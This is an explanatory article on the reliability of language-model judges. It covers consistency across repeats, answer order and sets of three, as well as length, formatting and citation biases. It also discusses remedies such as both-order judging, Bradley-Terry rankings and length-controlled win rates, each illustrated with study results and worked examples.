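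When someone has to act on each verdict, a judge must be right about individual outputs as well as accurate on average. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish between estimating how many outputs are toxic and deciding which ones to block. A judge that blocks ten harmless outputs and allows ten toxic ones has made twenty wrong decisions, but its estimate of the number of toxic outputs is exactly right because the errors cancel out.

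## Consistency across repeats, orders and sets of three

An agreement rate usually uses one verdict per pair. If someone asks a judge twice which of two sentences about a frisbee is better and gets A and then B, at most one answer can match a person's choice. Someone who asked only once wouldn't know whether they got the matching answer.

For a pairwise judge, consistency involves three separate demands:

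- *Repeats*: the judge gives the same verdict when it receives exactly the same prompt again. The usual name for this is *test-retest reliability*.
- *Order*: the judge prefers the same text after the two texts swap places. A judge that tends to favour a text because of its place in the prompt has a *position bias*.
- *Sets of three*: a judge that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. This property is *transitivity*. If the judge prefers Z to X instead, its verdicts form a cycle.

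A judge can pass one of these tests and fail another, and passing all three doesn't make its judgments correct. For example, a judge that always chose the sentence that came first alphabetically would be consistent, but its choices wouldn't depend on the quality of the sentences.

### Asking the same question again

Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable word and give the same reply, although small numerical differences on the provider's computers can still change it.

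In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on the same material. One task was to compare pairs of MT-Bench conversations. Another, from the SummaC benchmark, was to decide whether a summary is factually consistent with its article. The first two columns of figures give each judge's agreement with itself as Krippendorff's alpha. The last three give its balanced accuracy on the summaries against human labels.

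| Judge | Self-agreement: MT-Bench | Self-agreement: summaries | Accuracy: one run | Accuracy: majority of three | Accuracy: no random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.265 | 0.326 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.507 | 0.628 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.563 | 0.788 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

People who judged the same MT-Bench conversations had an alpha of 0.478, so Llama's verdicts were less consistent across runs than the verdicts of different people. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the pairs.

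A larger study, *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict this. It tested 15 judges in over 150,000 evaluations, and the strongest, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a *repetition stability* of 0.95 or more at temperature 1. This is the share of runs that give the most common verdict, averaged over all questions. The measure is lenient. With three runs and two possible answers, a coin would average 0.75, because it lands the same way all three times in a quarter of cases and two times out of three in the rest. Qwen 3's 61.3% would become at most 0.87 on this scale. But GPT-4o scored 1.00 on MT-Bench, so some judges do repeat their verdicts almost perfectly.

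Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used fewer questions and many more repeats. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. The *flip rate* of a question is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (runs giving the most common verdict) / (all runs)

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Most of the instability came from a few questions. For each judge, eight of the 29 questions had a flip rate above 20%, and one question reached 56%, meaning the most common of the three possible verdicts (A, B or tie) came up in just 22 of 50 runs.

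Yagubyan concludes that about one comparison in seven would change on a rerun. That figure is probably too low, because the flip rate measures how often a single run departs from the judge's usual verdict, and on a rerun either of the two runs can depart from it. At a flip rate of 20%, two runs differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

However, the 50 runs weren't exact repeats. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so position bias may have caused some of the flips. The answers were also chosen to be close in quality, with average marks of 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten, and a judge would probably flip less often on pairs that differed more. At temperature 0, the average flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, though one question still reached 50%.

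One remedy is to ask several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90%, and 11 runs to 95%. How much voting helps depends on how strongly the judge leans towards one answer:

| The judge's usual verdict comes up in | One run finds it | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
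| 80% of runs | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 60% of runs | 60% | 65% | 75% |

Voting across repeated runs is least effective on the unstable questions that most need it. The 15 least stable questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%.

Switching off random sampling takes less compute than voting over repeated runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it makes a judge less accurate, but the losses in their table, 0.2 to 0.7 points, are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. They have better evidence for voting, since the majority of three runs beat the verdict without sampling by 1.4 to 3.0 points, perhaps because a vote partly reflects the strength of the judge's preference.

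### A judge that always answers A

A judge that answers A to every prompt has perfect test-retest reliability, but its verdicts carry no information about the texts. With such a judge, a new system wins every comparison if the developer always puts its sentence first, and about half if the order is random, which looks like a close contest.

Some real judges combine very high repeatability with a marked dependence on order. These are selected results from Shi and colleagues, who used MT-Bench and DevBench, a benchmark of software development tasks:

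| Judge | Benchmark | Repetition stability | Same verdict after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 1.00 | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | MT-Bench | 1.00 | 67% |
| GPT-4 | MT-Bench | 0.97 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DevBench | 0.99 | 89% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | DevBench | 0.90 | 23% |

GPT-4o gave almost the same answer every time to a given prompt, but on about a quarter of the pairs it chose a different winner when the two texts swapped places. Measuring repeats first was sensible because if a judge often changes its verdict on an identical prompt, some of the changes after a swap will be unrelated to order.

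### Swapping the two texts

Early judges were often inconsistent when the two answers were very similar. To produce such pairs, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice in a 2023 study. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. Its consistency rose to 56.2% when the team renamed the assistants, because part of its bias was toward the name "Assistant A".

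A judge's written reasons can also change with the order of the answers. When GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it described whichever came first as more detailed.

Order matters less when one text is clearly better. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs when comparing answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% when comparing GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Its consistency was also higher on mathematics and coding questions (86%) than on writing questions (42%), which are closer to the task of judging everyday sentences.

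Shi and colleagues also found that consistency rose with the gap in quality between the two texts. However, they estimated that gap from the judges' own verdicts, as the distance of a system's win rate from 50%, and counted conflicting verdicts across the two orders as half a win. A judge that reversed its verdict on every pair when the order changed would therefore give both systems a win rate of exactly 50% and a gap of zero, however different they were, so part of the relationship comes from how the gap was measured. The comparison with LLaMA-13B doesn't have this weakness, and it shows the same pattern.

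More recent judges range from almost no position bias to a great deal. In their 2026 study of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues showed every MT-Bench pair in both orders and calculated:

position bias = | share of verdicts for the text in first place − 0.5 |

Each text is placed first once, so a judge that prefers the same text in both orders chooses first place exactly half the time and has a bias of 0. The always-A judge chooses first place every time and has a bias of 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest bias, 0.002, and Qwen 3 8B had the highest, 0.192. The measure doesn't show which place a judge favors, so Qwen chose first place either 69.2% or 30.8% of the time.

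Qwen 3 8B also had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992, among the judges for which it was measured. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. The example of the always-A judge shows that reliability and bias are independent, although Norman and colleagues call this combination a paradox.

The measure can miss position bias because opposite tendencies cancel out. If a judge picks whichever text comes first in both orders on 20% of pairs, and whichever comes second in both orders on another 20%, its measured bias is 0 even though order decides 40% of the pairs.

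This measure can also overstate position bias if the judge declares ties. A judge with no position preference that declares ties on 20% of pairs would choose the first text on 40% of them, which would register as a bias of 0.10. Ties may have affected the published figures. Llama 3.3 70B has a reported bias of 0.057, which without ties would require reversals on at least 11.4% of pairs, but its reported reversal rate is only 7.7%. Ties could therefore also account for part of Qwen's bias of 0.192.

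The share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped is easier to interpret. Among the 16 judges tested, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench, so harder questions don't always make a judge more dependent on order.

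### From choices to scores

A judge that handles one question well may depend mostly on order for another. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. They swapped the sets at random, so the more diverse set should have come second about half the time, but GPT-4o chose the second set in 87.0% of pairs. If it judged some pairs on their merits and always chose the second set in the rest, position decided 74% of the pairs, since 0.74 + 0.26/2 = 0.87.

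Random swapping would have kept this bias from favouring any one method of writing the sentences, but most individual verdicts would still have been useless. The team needed to know which set in each pair was more diverse, so it had GPT-4o score each set from 1 to 5 instead. It had each set scored five times and chose the one with the higher average. It also added examples that people had scored. On 70 pairs, the resulting preferences matched those of five human annotators 80.6% of the time on average.

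That is good evidence that the new procedure as a whole worked, but it doesn't show that the change to scores was responsible. The paper's sample request still gives GPT-4o both sets together, so their order could affect the scores. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tried a similar change, asking for two scores instead of a winner. GPT-3.5's consistency rose from 46.2% to 55.0%, but GPT-4's fell from 65.0% to 51.2%.

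Scoring each text in a separate request avoids order effects, but the scores have other problems. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale. In Yagubyan's study, a single score out of ten had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, while the average difference between the two answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. *TrustJudge* (2025) also reports cases in which a judge gave one text the lower score but preferred it in a direct comparison.

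### Counting a conflict as a tie

The most common remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues did this, counting a win only if the same text won both times and treating any conflict as a tie.

Suppose a developer compares a new system's sentences with an old system's on ten word sets:

| Pairs | Winner when the new sentence is first | Winner when the old sentence is first | Result |
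|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | new | new | new wins |
| 5–6 | old | old | old wins |
| 7–9 | new | old | tie |
| 10 | old | new | tie |

The new system would have won seven of the ten with its sentence always first, and five with the old sentence always first. After the remedy, it has four wins, two losses and four ties. If a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 60%, midway between the two one-sided results, and the win rate no longer depends on which system the developer listed first.

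Judging each pair once, in a random order, requires fewer judgments. The expected win rate is also 60%, but the order now decides pairs 7 to 10, so the new system could win anywhere from four to eight. This variation could easily reverse the conclusion with only ten pairs, though it hardly matters with thousands.

The remedy prevents either system from winning because of position, but it also hides how much position mattered. In each of the four ties, the judge chose a winner both times but changed its choice when the order was swapped. It favoured the sentence shown first in three of those pairs and the one shown second in the other, but the final score treats all four as pairs of equally good sentences. The always-A judge would produce ten ties and a win rate of 50%, the same result as for two equal systems.

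Some of the ties may come from the judge's inconsistency between repeats rather than from position bias. A judge with no position bias and a flip rate of 20% on some pair will contradict itself in 32% of double readings, and the remedy will record each of those as a tie. The developer would have to repeat each order several times to tell the two causes apart.

The remedy also creates more ties, so the rule for counting them matters more. Under CommonGen-Lite's rule, the new system's rate would be 80% and the old system's 60%. Reporting the number of conflicts separately from the judge's own tie verdicts would avoid most of this confusion without extra work.

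Where the provider reveals the probability of each answer, averaging the probabilities across both orders keeps information that the simple rule discards. Suppose the judge gives the new sentence a 95% chance of winning when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. Under the simple rule, this is a tie. The average is 67.5%, which reflects the judge's fairly strong lean towards the new sentence.

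### Three texts and no best one

A judge can repeat itself perfectly, ignore the order completely and still produce a cycle. Suppose it chooses whichever of two sentences is better on at least two of three criteria, and ranks three sentences like this:

| Sentence | Coverage | Naturalness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: A frisbee is thrown by a girl and caught by a dog. | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Y: The dog runs across the park and catches the frisbee in its mouth. | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
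| Z: The dog has got a frisbee. | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Sentence X beats Y on coverage and brevity, Y beats Z on coverage and naturalness, and Z beats X on naturalness and brevity. Each verdict is reasonable on its own, but together they don't identify a best sentence. In a knockout contest, the sentence that enters last wins.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cases in AlpacaEval. They chose four sets of three chatbots and had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long out of date, compare the answers to each instruction. They ran every comparison twice in each order and averaged the judge's probabilities.

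The team counted violations in two ways. The strict count includes only true cycles. The broader count treats an average probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and also includes patterns such as X beating Y and Y beating Z, but X only tying with Z. The figures are percentages of instructions.

| The three chatbots | GPT-4 Turbo: broad | GPT-4 Turbo: strict | GPT-3.5 Turbo: broad | GPT-3.5 Turbo: strict |
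|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| Best well ahead, other two close | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Top two close, third well behind | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| All similar | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

True cycles were rare. Three coin tosses would produce one 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo's low strict figures are weak evidence that it judges well. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases decided its preferences once they had averaged out the effect of order, and a fixed bias, such as the preference for sentences that come early in the alphabet, is transitive and so produces no cycles.

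Some of the patterns in the broad count are arguably not errors. Both Xu and colleagues and *TrustJudge* treat it as inconsistent when a judge ties X with Y and Y with Z but prefers X to Z. We should expect this from a judge that can't detect small differences. If sentences X, Y and Z deserve 8, 6 and 4 out of ten, and the judge notices only gaps of three or more, it will tie X with Y and Y with Z, and correctly prefer X to Z.

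Xu and colleagues attribute the violations to position bias and to the judge's shifting criteria, as in the example of the three sentences. Their evidence for position bias is much stronger. With the three similar chatbots, GPT-4 Turbo had 68 violations in the broad count. Only one was among the 217 instructions on which all three of its preferences stayed the same when the responses were swapped. The other 67 were among the 588 on which at least one preference changed. Those 588 probably also include most of the close contests, so order may not be the only cause, but these results give little sign that the judge has stable but circular preferences.

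Improving one kind of consistency can worsen another. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, all three preferences stayed the same after a swap in order on 301 instructions, up from 217. But violations of transitivity also rose, from 68 to 153, which a test of order alone would have missed.

### Why the opponent matters

Leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and CommonGen-Lite compare every system with the same baseline. Their rankings depend on transitivity, the assumption that if system K does better than system L against the baseline, K is also better than L.

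Suppose K beats L in 55% of comparisons, L beats M in 55%, and M beats K in 55%. The ranking then depends entirely on which of them is the fixed opponent:

| Fixed opponent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | M (55%) | K (50%) | L (45%) |
| L | K (55%) | L (50%) | M (45%) |
| M | L (55%) | M (50%) | K (45%) |

Xu and colleagues found one cycle among 20 chatbots when they used a single call in a random order: Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5 72B. They found no cycles when they averaged over both orders and repeated calls. Averaging still left smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-4o 50% of the time, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time.

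Irregularities of this size can change a ranking when systems are close. The team produced 20 rankings by using each of the 20 chatbots in turn as the fixed opponent. Only 20% of the chatbots held the same place in all 20 rankings, and on average 61% held the same place in any two. Many of the changes may be swaps between neighbours with almost equal win rates, but developers often compete for those places.

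The alternative is a *round robin*, in which every system meets every other. To turn the results into a ranking, Xu and colleagues used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each system i a strength sᵢ and assumes that:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))

Equal strengths give a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.75 gives 68%, as for GPT-4o against Claude 3 Opus. Only the differences between strengths matter, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. If Wᵢⱼ is the number of times that i beat j, the best strengths are those that maximise this sum over all ordered pairs of systems:

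Σ Wᵢⱼ × ln P(i beats j)

Xu and colleagues added up the judge's probabilities instead of whole wins, so a narrow preference counted for less than a strong one.

The model assumes there are no cycles and finds the single scale that best fits the results. In the example with K, L and M, each system wins half of its comparisons overall, so all three get the same strength and the model predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. That is a fairer summary than any of the three rankings, but three evenly matched systems would get the same result. Comparing the predicted win rates with the observed ones would distinguish the two cases.

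The practical gain was modest. Xu and colleagues compared their rankings with one based on votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. They used the Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs of systems two rankings put in the same order. After a correction for length, it rose from 82.1% with AlpacaEval's fixed opponent to 86.3% with the round robin. For 20 chatbots, that means the number of pairs in the same order as in the human ranking rose from 173 to 177 out of 190.

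For 20 systems, a full round robin also takes ten times as many pairings as comparing each system with one fixed opponent. To reduce the number of pairings, Xu and colleagues propose a tournament in which a new system is first compared with a random opponent and then, repeatedly, with the one whose estimated strength is closest to its own. Adding a system to a leaderboard of 20 then takes about five pairings instead of 20, and the resulting rankings matched people's votes almost as well as those from the full round robin.

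## Length and presentation

A judge that always chose the longer of two texts would be perfectly consistent, but it would reward anyone who padded their writing.

*Length bias* is a tendency to favour a longer text beyond what its added content earns. The second half of the definition matters because longer texts are often better. Here are two pairs of sentences for *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*:

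| Sentence A | Sentence B | What B's extra words do |
|---|---|---|
| The dog catches the frisbee. | The dog catches the frisbee that the girl throws. | add a required fact, the throw |
| The dog catches the frisbee that the girl throws. | The dog catches the frisbee that the girl throws, and it is her frisbee that the dog catches. | repeat the catch |

B should win the first pair because it covers more of what the task requires. In the second pair, a preference for B is length bias, and A would win under CommonGen-Lite's rule, which favours the shorter of two sentences about the same scene.

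Many additions fall between these two. "On a sunny afternoon in the park" adds information that nobody asked for. It has little value in a one-sentence exercise but might have more in a story, so measuring a judge's length bias requires some view of what the task called for.

### Padding and formatting

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges favour repetitive answers. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded items in front of the originals, so a list of five items became a list of ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases (21 of 23), and GPT-4 did so in 8.7% (two of 23). All three judges correctly declared a tie between identical answers, so GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 apparently treated the reworded items as new content.

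Those judges are long out of date. Soumik (2026) ran a newer test in *Judging the Judges*, a different paper from Shi and colleagues' study of the same name. The test used 50 pairs in which one text was about 2.8 times as long as the other but designed to be no better. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer text minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. Another set of pairs had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a notation for headings, bold type and bullet points.

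| Judge | Preference for the longer text | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama's +0.44 means it chose the longer text 22 more times than the shorter one. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter text only six more times than the longer one, which could be chance. Whether zero is the ideal score is also debatable. Soumik counts a tie as the correct verdict, but a reader could reasonably prefer the shorter of two texts with the same information.

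In another 25 pairs, the shorter text was a cut-off version of the longer one, and each of the five judges chose the complete text in 88% to 100% of cases. A judge that always picked the longer text would score 100% on this test, so the results are informative only alongside those for the padded pairs. GPT-4o and Claude did well on both, as a judge that responds to content should.

Four of the five judges preferred Markdown more strongly than they preferred length. Formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Although the human sample is small, the gap is wide.

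In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that length matters mainly because longer texts carry more information. They had GPT-4 write answers under different instructions and then judge them against its ordinary answers. Pasting the same answer three times lowered its win rate, and so did filling it with broad, unrelated details. Asking for a detailed answer raised the win rate, and asking for a concise one lowered it.

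This shows that GPT-4 didn't simply count words. But extra information isn't always what the reader wanted. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the task was deciding whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose a discussion of several hundred words, while people preferred the concise answer. This is still length bias under the definition above, because the extra information didn't justify that choice.

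### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as its baseline, gave developers a strong incentive to make their models' answers longer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be as concise or as detailed as possible and compared the results with its ordinary answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

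Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They first fit a regression to the judge's verdicts. For model m, baseline b and instruction x:

P(m beats b) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

Here logistic(z) is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The three terms inside the brackets represent different influences on the verdict:

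- θₘ − θ_b is the general difference between the two models.
- φ × tanh(d / s) is the effect of length. The difference in length is d, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh curve levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length matters less.
- (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ allows for the difficulty of the instruction, since the baseline may be better at some tasks than at others.

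The second step sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all the instructions to get the *length-controlled win rate*. Suppose the general difference is −0.5, φ is 1, the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the third term is zero. The length term is then tanh(1) = 0.76, so the total is 0.26 and the predicted chance of winning is 56%. Setting the length term to zero lowers that chance to 38%.

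The correction made it much harder to raise a model's leaderboard score by asking it for longer answers. As the requested length varied, the baseline's score had ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%; with the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. An older version of GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places, and a model based on Mistral, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight.

Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Those voters may like long answers too, so the rise suggests that the judge had favored long answers more than people did. The evidence is not conclusive, since the test comparing the two correlations gave a p-value of 0.07.

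Length-controlled win rates can still be gamed to some extent. Dubois and colleagues cut most of one model's answers to a few characters and left intact only the good ones that were close to the baseline in length. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced this to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for.

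A more basic objection is that holding length fixed can remove credit for coverage. Suppose a judge with no length bias compares a model with a baseline on 100 hockey summaries. In 50 of them, the model includes a required fact that the baseline omits, which makes its text longer, and it wins 80% of the time. In the other 50, the two texts have the same content and length, and the model wins half the time. Its raw win rate is 65%. The regression includes a variable for length but none for the missing facts, so it attributes the extra wins to length and predicts a win rate of about 50% for texts of equal length, which removes the model's whole advantage.

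Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes outputs should be compared at equal length. This assumption is reasonable when the task sets a length, as CommonGen does by asking for one short sentence. It is harder to defend for open questions, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many of these have no well-defined expected length.

Hu and colleagues avoid relying on a regression's prediction by comparing each answer with a baseline answer from the same length range. This only partly meets the objection, since an answer that needed more words to cover the question is compared with a baseline of similar length. But if the baseline is padded, the answer with better coverage can still win.

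### What a near-zero correlation means

Norman and colleagues measured length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge and below 0.005 for 17 of them. Norman and colleagues suggest that length is a much smaller practical concern than it was in 2023, though they caution that they used only one prompt.

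On these pairs and with this prompt, the longer answer had almost no overall advantage. This doesn't show that the judges would resist padding, because the answers differed in quality as well as length. Suppose that in 100 pairs the longer text is better in 20, worse in 40 and equally good in 40. A fair judge would choose the longer text 20 times, choose the shorter one 40 times and call the rest ties. A judge that also chose the longer text in half of the equal pairs would choose each 40 times, and the correlation would be close to zero if the length differences were similar. If longer answers were usually better, a near-zero correlation could indicate a bias against length.

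Norman and colleagues' 21 judges included all five of Soumik's, so the results can be compared directly. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.0011 in Norman and colleagues' study but the strongest preference for longer texts in Soumik's. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.0025 in Norman and colleagues' study and the second strongest preference for longer texts in Soumik's.

The correlations are also surprisingly small, even for judges unaffected by length. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would often produce values between 0.01 and 0.02. This may be luck, because the judges mostly agreed with each other and their results therefore aren't independent. But an error in combining the two orders could have the same effect. If a calculation reversed the verdict after a swap but not the length difference, the two orders would cancel out. Any judge unaffected by order would then have a correlation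 near zero, however strongly it favored long answers. Calculating the same correlation for the human votes would give a useful comparison.

The correlation was much higher on news summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the results. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, with an average correlation of about 0.25. Norman and colleagues also used two of these judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss 120B.

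The team then held every summary to about 10% of its article's length. A program counted the words and sent each summary back for revision until it was close enough. The average difference in length between the winning and losing summaries fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary won only 57% of the time. The correlation fell less, to about 0.16.

This study didn't hold quality constant either. An extra 14 words in a short summary can hold another finding from the article, so some of the 74% may have been deserved. The experiment does show that length, together with whatever came with it, strongly influenced the verdicts. Once the lengths were nearly equal, the order of the summaries became the bigger problem. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

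### Judges with different tastes

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, went further towards separating length from content. They studied human votes on answers to scientific questions, with 12,249 usable comparisons from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA. Four judges compared the same pairs. The researchers used a regression to estimate how each feature of an answer, including how much of its content the other answer lacked, affected its chance of winning when the other features were held constant.

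The table gives the change in the chance of winning, in percentage points, when an answer's length advantage grows by one standard deviation.

| Who judged | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.1 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.1 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | +9.4 | +5.9 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | −0.04 (not significant) | +2.0 (not significant) |

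Three of the four judges favoured longer answers in both collections, while Skywork showed no clear preference in either. Hou and colleagues suggest that Skywork may differ because it is the only one trained specifically to judge, but this is a guess, since the study included just one such model.

The human results make it harder to call the three model judges biased toward length everywhere. On SciArena the judges preferred longer answers and people didn't, but on ResearchQA people preferred them more strongly than any of the judges did. All the ResearchQA answers came from the same two models, so the apparent preference for length may partly reflect other differences between those models. The measure of content is also rough, because it estimates how much of one text's meaning overlaps with the other's, not whether the added material is correct or useful.

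Telling the judges to ignore length made little difference. On SciArena, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same. Many judging prompts include such an instruction, which may therefore have less effect than intended.

Citations influenced the verdicts too. On SciArena, people slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources (+1.8 points), and the four judges preferred them more strongly (+5.2 to +7.5). People also preferred answers with fewer citations overall (−3.5 points), and Skywork's preference for them was much stronger (−12.8).

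Unlike the human raters, the judges saw the references but couldn't open the sources. To find out what the judges were responding to, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one ResearchQA answer in each pair and left its text alone. Scrambled titles or wrong publication years lowered preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Wrong years in the past lowered it more than years in the future, even though future years are obviously impossible. Attaching the web links to the wrong titles, a serious fault for anyone trying to check a claim, lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points. The references evidently affected the judges' preferences, but it isn't clear that the judges were checking whether the references were valid.

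### Comparing two texts or scoring each alone

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Comparative Trap* that pairwise comparison amplifies a judge's preference for surface features such as wordiness and an authoritative tone. They compare this to a job interview in which the more fluent speaker beats the candidate with better technical skills.

The main test uses 319 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks attractive but doesn't follow it. In one pair, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other lists applications in medicine, finance and several other fields. People chose the answer about the vacuum cleaner, while GPT-3.5 chose the list for its breadth.

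Jeong and colleagues also used two sets of more ordinary answers: 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench and 358 chat pairs from RewardBench. In the pointwise setting, the answer with the higher score won. The table shows how often the judges matched the human labels, in percent.

| Judge | LLMBar: pointwise | LLMBar: pairwise | MT-Bench: pointwise | MT-Bench: pairwise | RewardBench: pointwise | RewardBench: pairwise |
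|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

Scoring the two outputs separately worked better than comparing them on the deceptive pairs, but worse on the ordinary ones. For GPT-4o, though, the difference on LLMBar was only six pairs out of 319.

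The experiment measures how often attractive wrong answers fool a judge, but it doesn't separate the effects of length and tone, so the claim about those two features is an interpretation. Jeong and colleagues found some evidence for the broader claim that comparison distracts the judge. They read the explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts, and 64 correctly described the weakness of the answer the judge chose.

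In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) found that model judges did much better when shown both texts. They collected 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, which native speakers graded from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, fit with local culture or local factual accuracy. Eight model judges then graded the answers in 1,766 of these pairs, either one at a time or side by side. Grading side by side improved every judge's accuracy in predicting people's preferences by 10.5 to 18 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42.9% to 58.0%.

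In this study, "pairwise" means that the judge graded both answers together instead of choosing a winner, and the researchers inferred a preference from the grades. Some of the gain may come from avoiding accidental ties, since two separate grades on a five-point scale will often be the same. But the grades also moved closer to the human ones, so avoiding ties can't be the whole explanation. Showing the judge a second answer helped more than showing it three graded examples.

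*MENLO* doesn't measure length bias, and it treats tone as part of quality. One of its prompts comes from someone who feels lost and has been "stuck in neutral for weeks". A warm reply may well be better there than a confident lecture, so a judge that ignored tone would miss something people care about.

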